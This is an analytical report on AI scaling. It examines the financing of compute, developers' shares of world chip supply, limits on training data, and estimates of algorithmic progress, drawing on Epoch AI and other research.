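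No developer can pay for commitments like these out of profits, so lenders must be willing to finance them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined one case. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can seek to recover their money from the chips and, for most of the debt, from Broadcom, the chip supplier. Investors committed $34.5 billion on these terms, plus $15.2 billion for five data centres with conditional support from Google. They committed much of this money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

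Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but it depends heavily on financial support from suppliers. Broadcom's support covers $30 billion of the $34.5 billion. Investors without that support, who are also repaid last, wanted 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest supported part. The big cloud companies' finances are also stretched. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed their operating cash flow.

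Money also limits world supply. Capital spending by the big cloud companies grows about 70% a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 gives about 2.5×, which matches the growth in chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that the AI industry's capital spending will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Four more years of 70% growth would multiply it by about eight. So even 2.5× a year, the slow rate in this comparison, would require roughly 7% or 8% of today's world output by 2030.

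### Outgrowing the world's supply

OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's. It could do this because others used most of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute. The rest went to uses such as recommending posts and adverts, serving cloud customers and running smaller companies' models.

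Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

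A developer raises its share by outbidding other users. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much compute.

But a share can't exceed 100%, and growth that comes from raising it stops when the other users run out or refuse to sell. The time until a group of developers reaches some ceiling is

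years = ln(ceiling / current share) / ln(their growth / world growth)

Take OpenAI and Anthropic, with 20% between them at the end of 2025 (the top of Epoch AI's range of 15% to 20%), and let their compute grow 4× a year. If the world's stock keeps tripling, they reach 50% after ln 2.5 / ln 1.33 = 3.2 years, in early 2029. Other assumptions give other dates:

| Ceiling | World stock grows 3× a year | World stock grows 2.5× a year |
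|---|---|---|
| 40% | mid-2028 | mid-2027 |
| 50% | early 2029 | end of 2027 |
| 80% | late 2030 | end of 2028 |

Starting from 15% instead of 20% delays the early-2029 date by a year. World growth matters more here than the ceiling. It probably lies between the rates in the two columns, since the stock tripled in 2025 but sales are growing 2.5×.

After that, the developers can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To sustain growth of 4× a year, the industry would have to multiply its capital spending by about 2.7 every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically by then. Even if it hasn't, Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop, because a constant budget still adds chips every year and the chips still improve.

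### How a developer divides its compute

Developers use most of their chips for work other than training their next model. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on running its models, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers.

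Final training runs, the ones that produce released models, are a small part of R&D. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for three companies:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

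The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. These are shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

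"Final runs" here include RL, and the estimates don't separate it from pre-training. RL uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating attempts, so a developer that shifts chips from pre-training to RL will perform fewer FLOP with the same hardware. AI agents that do research also need chips. Anthropic estimated that they used about 12% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

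The compute for a developer's largest run equals its fleet multiplied by several shares, any of which can fall. The example below starts from OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The share for the largest run and all of the second year's figures are invented, and utilisation is 40%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet (H100 equivalents) | 1.7 million | 6.8 million |
| Share for R&D | 50% | 40% |
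| Share of R&D for final runs | 10% | 5% |
| Largest run's share of final runs | 50% | 50% |
| Largest run (FLOP) | 5.4 × 10^26 | 8.6 × 10^26 |

The fleet quadruples, but the largest run grows only 1.6×. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, where compute spending grew 4× a year while most of the models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each. User demand may also keep the largest run from growing as fast as the fleet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that in May 2026 demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

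Developers can also delay or limit training on purpose. Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, mentions a pre-training run that Anthropic has voluntarily put off until January 2027 to slow the frontier, and guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Kaplan has welcomed Pachocki's proposal that laboratories agree on limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Limits of this kind can't be predicted from the supply of chips or money.

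### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI projected that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It considered limits from power, chips, data and the delays inside very large clusters. Training compute would reach that level in six years if it grew 4× a year from Gemini Ultra in December 2023.

Grok 4 was on Epoch AI's projected path in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By December 2026 the path reaches 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than six times the largest known run. Colossus 2 could finish a run of that size in about two months, so hardware has kept up with the projection, though as far as outsiders can tell, training runs have fallen behind it. This gap doesn't refute the projection, because Epoch AI projected what would be possible, not what developers would choose to do. But it does mean forecasters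 can't use the projection to estimate the training compute of the largest model in 2030.

If 5 × 10^26 FLOP is still the record at the end of 2026, the limits in this section give these results:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Largest run at end of 2030 (FLOP) | Reaches 2 × 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 5× | 3.1 × 10^29 | 2030 |
| Runs stop lengthening | 3.6× | 8 × 10^28 | 2031 |
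| The same, and developers stop gaining share at the end of 2028 | 3.6×, then 2.5× | 4 × 10^28 | 2032 |
| Runs stop lengthening and developers gain no share at all | 2.5× | 2 × 10^28 | 2033 |
| Runs grow as the best models have since GPT-4 | 1.6× | 3 × 10^27 | 2039 |

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 8.6 months on about 22 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. At $2 per H100-hour it would cost about $280 billion today, or $56 billion in 2030 if performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49× a year. To afford it at the 2030 price, a developer that still spent half its compute budget on R&D, and a tenth of that half on final runs, would need a compute budget of $1.1 trillion a year.

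## Checking whether there is enough training data

A larger training run needs more text as well as more chips. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would train on about 820 trillion tokens. That is almost 23 times the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3, which is one of the largest amounts any developer has disclosed.

### The stock of public text

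Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate of the supply and revised it in 2024. The revision uses Google's index as a stand-in for the public web. Its central figures are:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes of plain text per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Letting each figure vary over its plausible range gives a median of 510 trillion. The least certain figure is the number of pages, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

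| Source | Median (trillions of tokens) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 | none given |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 | none given |

Much of this text is too low in quality to train on. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10% to 40% of web text is usable after duplicates are removed. They then multiply the remainder by up to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, estimates this "effective stock" at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Without counting repeated use, there are very roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text.

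### The forecast and its record

Villalobos and colleagues estimated demand for training data by averaging two projections. One starts with a training set of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and assumes that training sets keep growing at their past rate of 2.4× a year. The other starts from projected compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. At the median, demand reaches the stock of data in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI gives an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. If developers train on five times as many tokens per parameter as is compute-optimal, demand reaches the stock in 2027.

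The 2022 version wrongly predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens of such text, roughly half from curated sources such as books and papers. Later work found that well-filtered web text can train models better than curated collections, and that repeating text does little harm at first. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. That April, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, a Stanford report was still warning that companies could run out within months, while Epoch AI had already changed its mind.

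It is too early to judge the 2024 revision, but disclosed demand is so far lower than it projected. Growth of 2.4× a year implies about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, while Qwen3 used 36 trillion in 2025. Compute is also lower. The largest known run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundredth of what a run would need to exhaust the stock. If that is still the record at the end of 2026, compute would reach the required level in late 2029 growing at 5× a year, early 2032 at 2.5× and late 2036 at 1.6×. Some papers nevertheless quote only the early end of the range. For example, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the date simply as 2026.

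### The text needed for 10^27 FLOP

With r tokens per active parameter, a run with compute C needs √(rC/6) tokens. For 10^27 FLOP, twice the largest known run, that gives:

| Tokens per parameter | Active parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) | Share of the effective stock | Passes over 100 trillion distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 2.9 | 58 | 19% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 129 | 43% | 1.3 |
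| 250 (as for A.X K2) | 0.8 | 204 | 68% | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.3 | 577 | 192% | 5.8 |

There is enough text for this run unless the developer overtrains very heavily or the stock is near the bottom of its range. The run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, however, would need eight passes over the same 100 trillion tokens at the compute-optimal ratio, and 18 at 100 tokens per parameter. Whether that is a shortage depends on how much a model learns from a repeated token compared with a new one.

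### Repeating the text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out. They replace the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (one less than the number of passes), and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. With 100 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives:

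| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Effective tokens (trillions) | Average worth of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 197 | 97% |
| 4 | 400 | 372 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 659 | 80% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 | 63% |
| 64 | 6,400 | 1,578 | 23% |

The effective number of tokens never exceeds 1,600 trillion, however many passes the model makes. A direct comparison supports the top rows of the table. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

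The formula predicts too low a loss when text is repeated many times, because it can't represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and its loss on new text rises. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Chinchilla formula, counts repeated tokens in full, and adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repeats, and N/U is the size of the model relative to the amount of unique text.

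Lovelace and colleagues compared the two laws by training the model that was optimal under each. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, Muennighoff's law predicted that 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data would be best, and that model reached a perplexity of 19.3. The optimum under the new law was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave a better perplexity of 17.7.

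*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated text with fresh text in models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. At up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeats fell to half the value of fresh text after four or five passes, far sooner than Muennighoff's formula implies. At 300 tokens per parameter, they fell to half after about ten passes. This helps developers, because the overtrained runs that need the most text also lose the least from repeating it. If these results hold for large models, two passes at A.X K2's ratio of tokens to parameters would do little harm, but the eight passes of a compute-optimal run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would go well past the point where repeats are worth half as much as fresh text.

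Chai and Xiong found that repeating the same chunk of text several times in a row did much more damage than spreading the repeats over the whole training run.

### Filtering less strictly

A developer can also avoid repeating data by discarding less of it. DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered public dataset, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal training run of 10^27 FLOP would need 15 passes through it.

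In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample if they were trained for long enough. Large models also benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because such documents still show which words occur together.

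Unfiltered text overtakes filtered text only when training uses a lot of compute. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text overtook a moderately filtered version, and about ten passes over a 10-billion-token sample. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project a crossover near 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times the compute of the largest known run. They expect filtering to remain useful while compute is scarce. For the runs forecast for this decade, the result is a reason to loosen filters as compute grows. It also means that the usable share of the web depends on the size of the run.

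### Synthetic text

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models alone reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Controlled experiments show that the usefulness of such text for training a new model depends on how it is made.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports results from training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When data was plentiful, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on ordinary pages. Training only on rephrased pages gave no speed-up, and training only on synthetic textbooks gave worse results than training on ordinary pages. The ordinary pages were unfiltered, so part of the speed-up may have come from rephrasing cleaning up the text,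 which good filtering would also have done.

The gains are smaller when the comparison is with better web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, usually half synthetic. Training on DCLM, a filtered web dataset, gave an average score of 13.8 over 12 benchmarks. Simply rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.1, while turning them into maths problems with worked solutions gave 15.3. Some of that gain may come from practising the format, since the benchmarks include maths problems. A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion, which keeps the compute needed for rewriting low.

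Two more experiments put a number on how far rewriting stretches scarce text:

- Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 200 million tokens of web text. Rephrasing every document 32 times was worth 1.48 times as much real text, and further rephrasing seemed unlikely to add much. Inserting written-out reasoning between the parts of each document raised the figure to 1.80.
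- Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, rewarded the rewriting model for staying faithful to the source and for covering what the new model hadn't yet learned. This yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times the effective tokens of plain repetition, for models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters.

In both cases, the rewriting model had been trained on far more text than the model trained on its rewrites. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, so some of its knowledge may have leaked into the rewrites. They argue that this doesn't explain all of the gain. This is the weakest point in applying these multipliers to the largest runs, because a frontier developer has no model trained on even more text to do the rewriting.

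The opposite worry is model collapse, in which rare material tends to disappear over several generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Kang and colleagues tested a single generation and found no such damage from rephrased text, but mixtures with generated textbooks did show the predicted pattern. Rewriting real documents looks much safer than generating text from scratch, though this test can't show what happens over several generations.

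### Other sources

Models can also train on code, images and video. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective number of tokens, even when models are tested on ordinary language. Adding all images and video to the indexed web would raise the raw stock from 510 to about 2,160 trillion tokens. If training datasets grow 2.4× a year, that would delay running out of data by only 20 months, even if a token of video taught a model as much as a token of text.

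Private text would have a similar effect. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms and messaging services each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, which would delay running out of data by about a year and a half. Using this text would seriously violate people's privacy, and it is divided among rival companies. Paying people to write would be even slower. Ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and paying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

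### Paying in compute

The refitted Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate how much extra compute would make up for a shortage of text. If a developer has half the compute-optimal amount of text and doesn't repeat any of it, a model 2.5 times the optimal size can reach the same loss with 26% more compute. With a quarter of the text, the model has to be 17 times the optimal size, and training takes 4.3 times the compute. With less than about a seventh, no model is large enough to reach that loss.

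Better training methods can reduce the amount of text a developer needs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a developer could do with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. They used weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero to discourage memorising, at up to 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). They estimated that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best result, which is the limit these methods would approach with infinitely many infinitely large models. A good part of that improvement is achievable in practice. One small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

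Baron and colleagues tested the idea with a more realistic budget. On 100 million tokens, the recipe from Lovelace and colleagues reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP and got worse with more compute. Adjusting weight decay and learning rate for each model and using ensembling lowered the loss to 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and just under 3.20 at 10^20. The point at which more compute stops helping therefore depends partly on the recipe, and published limits on repeating data may rise. Even so, using ten times the compute lowered the loss by only about 0.07.

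### Will data stall pre-training?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". People who share this view can cite Kim and colleagues, who put growth at 1.03× a year for web text and 4× for pre-training compute. They can also cite *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which attributes more of the efficiency gains since 2019 to better data than to model design. Patel and Han warn that the main driver of pre-training progress will stall if synthetic text can't extend the supply of data, though they see no particular reason to expect that.

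Others treat data as another expense. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) fits a formula that counts unique and total tokens separately, and uses it to divide a budget between acquiring text and training on it. When text is free, the result matches Chinchilla's. As text becomes more expensive, it becomes better to acquire less of it and train on it more times. The record of the 2022 forecast also supports this view, as does Anthropic's pre-training loss, which has fallen faster since early 2026, whereas a stall would have slowed the decline.

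The second view fits the evidence better for runs up to about 10^27 FLOP, where two or three passes over the usable web are enough for all but the most overtrained models. Beyond 10^28 FLOP, it relies on extrapolation, because the experiments on trading compute for data used a few hundred million tokens, about a hundred thousand times fewer than a frontier run. Trading compute for data also requires plentiful compute, so it helps least if chips and money run short at the same time as data.

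Closed laboratories could settle much of this, but they don't publish how many unique tokens they have, how often they repeat them or how much of their text is synthetic. Villalobos and colleagues had to infer the size of the training data for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, about 13 trillion tokens each, from estimated compute and the compute-optimal ratio. Patel and Han write that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained, but they don't give figures for any model. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 18 trillion tokens at the compute-optimal ratio. If it were 100 times overtrained, it would take about 180 trillion, more than all the distinct usable text in the central estimate. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the leading developers are years from a shortage or are already working around one.

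## Adjusting for better algorithms and better data

A FLOP used for training in 2026 achieves more than one used in 2020, because developers have found better model designs, data and training methods. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The name is a little misleading, since most estimates also include the effect of better data.

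Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen base year. Suppose late-2026 methods need a ninth of the compute that late-2024 methods needed for the same result. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 then has an effective compute of 9 × 10^26 FLOP, with late 2024 as the base.

Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.6× to about 60×. If training compute stopped growing, a thousandfold rise in effective compute would take 15 years at the lowest rate and 20 months at the highest.

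### Measuring the rate

The most direct method is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute with which anyone has reached it. If one model reaches the level with C₁ FLOP, and another does so m months later with C₂ FLOP, then

yearly gain = (C₁/C₂)^(12/m)

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. A tenfold saving in 7.5 months is 10^(12/7.5), or 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at such length before it answers that the extra tokens make it cost more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

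A single pair of models can give almost any rate, so researchers usually fit a formula to many. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla formula and let both of its penalties shrink with time:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since the base year, and a and b are the rates at which better methods shrink the penalties for limited size and limited data. These improvements have the same effect on the penalties as multiplying the parameters N by e^(at/α) and the training tokens D by e^(bt/β). Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a/α + b/β) a year, on top of any growth in actual compute.

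"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. The estimate comes from a model fitted to more than 200 evaluations of language models on two standard test texts. Halving every 8 months is a gain of 2.8× a year (2^(12/8)), which most people round to 3×. The 90% interval for the halving time was about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 64× and 1.5×.

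Other sources often give a much narrower range. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the same study, gives an interval of 5 to 14 months, or 1.8× to 5.3× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes roughly 2× to 6× from a 2024 study.

Even the wide interval assumes that the formula is right. The formula accounts for better methods using only the date, so it treats all developers as equally good at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, the fit attributes gains from better methods to compute, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If developers with poor methods make up for them with more compute, the estimate is too high. Anson Ho,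 the lead author of the 2024 study, calls this objection potentially devastating and accepts that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

### Using benchmarks instead of loss

Loss on a fixed text leaves out post-training and says little about what people want from a model. Benchmark scores come closer, but most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, S. They assumed that the score rises with the logarithm of training compute, F:

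S = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would need to raise ln F by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, each year, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6, annually.

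The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Using the Llama 2 models gives a gain of 4× a year, and using the Llama 3.1 models gives about 20×. The full range across the three Llama generations was 1× to 50×. A low k means that adding compute improves capability only a little, so better methods must explain more of the observed progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues also estimated k from every model with known compute, which gave 2.7× a year. That is probably too low, because the larger models are mostly newer ones with better methods, and the fit attributes the effect of those methods to compute.

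### Catching up is faster than leading

Scher's headline figure of 60× a year comes from the direct method, applied to models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Capability here is the score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them. These are the levels that count towards the headline figure:

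| Index level | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26× |
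| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |

A weighted average on the log scale gives 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. The median, which also includes three higher levels with very little data, is 16×.

One critic objected that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers were widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a big advance in comparison. Scher reran the analysis without the two models and got 44× and 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the figures were too high, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions, and because reasoning models do more of their computation after training.

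The average still depends heavily on level 45. Grok 3 set the first record at that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it about a week later with what was estimated to be a fraction of the compute. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a rate of about 3,000× a year at that level, which is also implausible, and leaving out the whole level cuts the average from 57× to 25×. The three series that run for more than two years all give between 9× and 16×. The median summarizes this data better than the average. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

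This is also a rate of catching up, whereas forecasting when AI will surpass people requires the rate of progress at the frontier. Developers who are behind can train on the output of the leader's model. An early example is DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's BERT language model, which kept 97% of the original's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. But developers don't learn how to build a better model by copying one. Catch-up rates can instead help forecast how soon smaller developers will be able to match today's best models.

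People also confuse these rates with how fast the cost of running models falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about 3. That 3× applies to inference and matches the 3× for pre-training only by coincidence.

### Better data or better models

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that overall training efficiency, including post-training, improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho then asks what could produce such gains. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. At that rate, its methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look all that different.

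Better data is one possible answer, and Patel and Han tested it in September 2026. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered scrape of the whole web. They trained combinations of recipes and datasets with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Since loss can't be compared between models trained on different text, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

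At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and six years of better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. Multiplying the two factors gives 44, but the measured gain from changing both at once was 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years. Multiplying separately measured improvements can therefore overstate progress substantially.

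Patel and Han give several reasons why data may matter less for large models:

- A small model has little capacity, so its text has to be chosen carefully. A large one can absorb poor text along with the good, which fits the finding by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto that larger models came to do better without filtering.
- Strict filtering leaves less text, and a large run would have to repeat it many times.
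- Many changes to model design exist to make large runs possible at all, by keeping them stable or by handling long documents. They save almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmark. Models trained on The Pile, a 2020 dataset with many patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did worse than those trained on the 2019 dataset, probably because such texts don't help much with everyday multiple-choice questions. The experiment also left out synthetic text and data written by paid experts, on which the leading developers spend billions of dollars. It is therefore good evidence that better data has been a large part of progress, but not a reliable guide to the exact share at the frontier.

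Nanochat, a small open model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, provides a rough check. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, compares it with GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. The essay attributes about 6× of this to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100, or 1.9× a year. As a guess, it splits the remaining 100× into 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from engineering.

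Companies report much larger gains. Magic claims that its latest recipe matches DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about 50 times less compute, and that it is more than ten times as efficient as the leading open models. Magic measured this by loss on text that its model hadn't trained on, and the inference company Fireworks checked the figures for the open models. The gain over DeepSeek's model ranges from 21 times on mathematics papers to 120 times on computer science papers, and Magic picked its data to favour programming and AI research. Outsiders can't test the claim on text of their own choosing until Magic releases the model.

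Magic also reports that its recipe became about 500 times as efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, or roughly 30× a year. Part of that gain was catching up, because by Magic's own figures, DeepSeek's recipe for V4 Pro is 5.6 times as efficient as the one Magic used in 2024. That makes Magic's rate a poor basis for forecasting progress across the industry.

### Gains that grow with scale

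The other answer to Ho's puzzle is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. A developer who adopts one of these improvements and keeps scaling up will appear to make algorithmic progress every year, even without inventing anything new.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such improvements in small models of up to 29 million parameters. They first undid, one at a time, the changes that separate a modern transformer from older designs. Most of these changes reduced training compute by less than a factor of two. Together, they gave a 7.9-fold saving over an LSTM, the design that dominated language modelling before the transformer and that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a 21.7-fold saving.

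They then compared how loss falls with compute for each design. The transformer's curve was steeper, so its advantage widened. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of loss and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and broke down the gains since 2012:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
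|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| From the 2020 scaling law to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

The total is 2.1× a year, somewhat less than the 2.8× in the 2024 study. The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a log scale, and both save more compute as training runs grow. For a small model, all the progress over those years comes to less than 100×.

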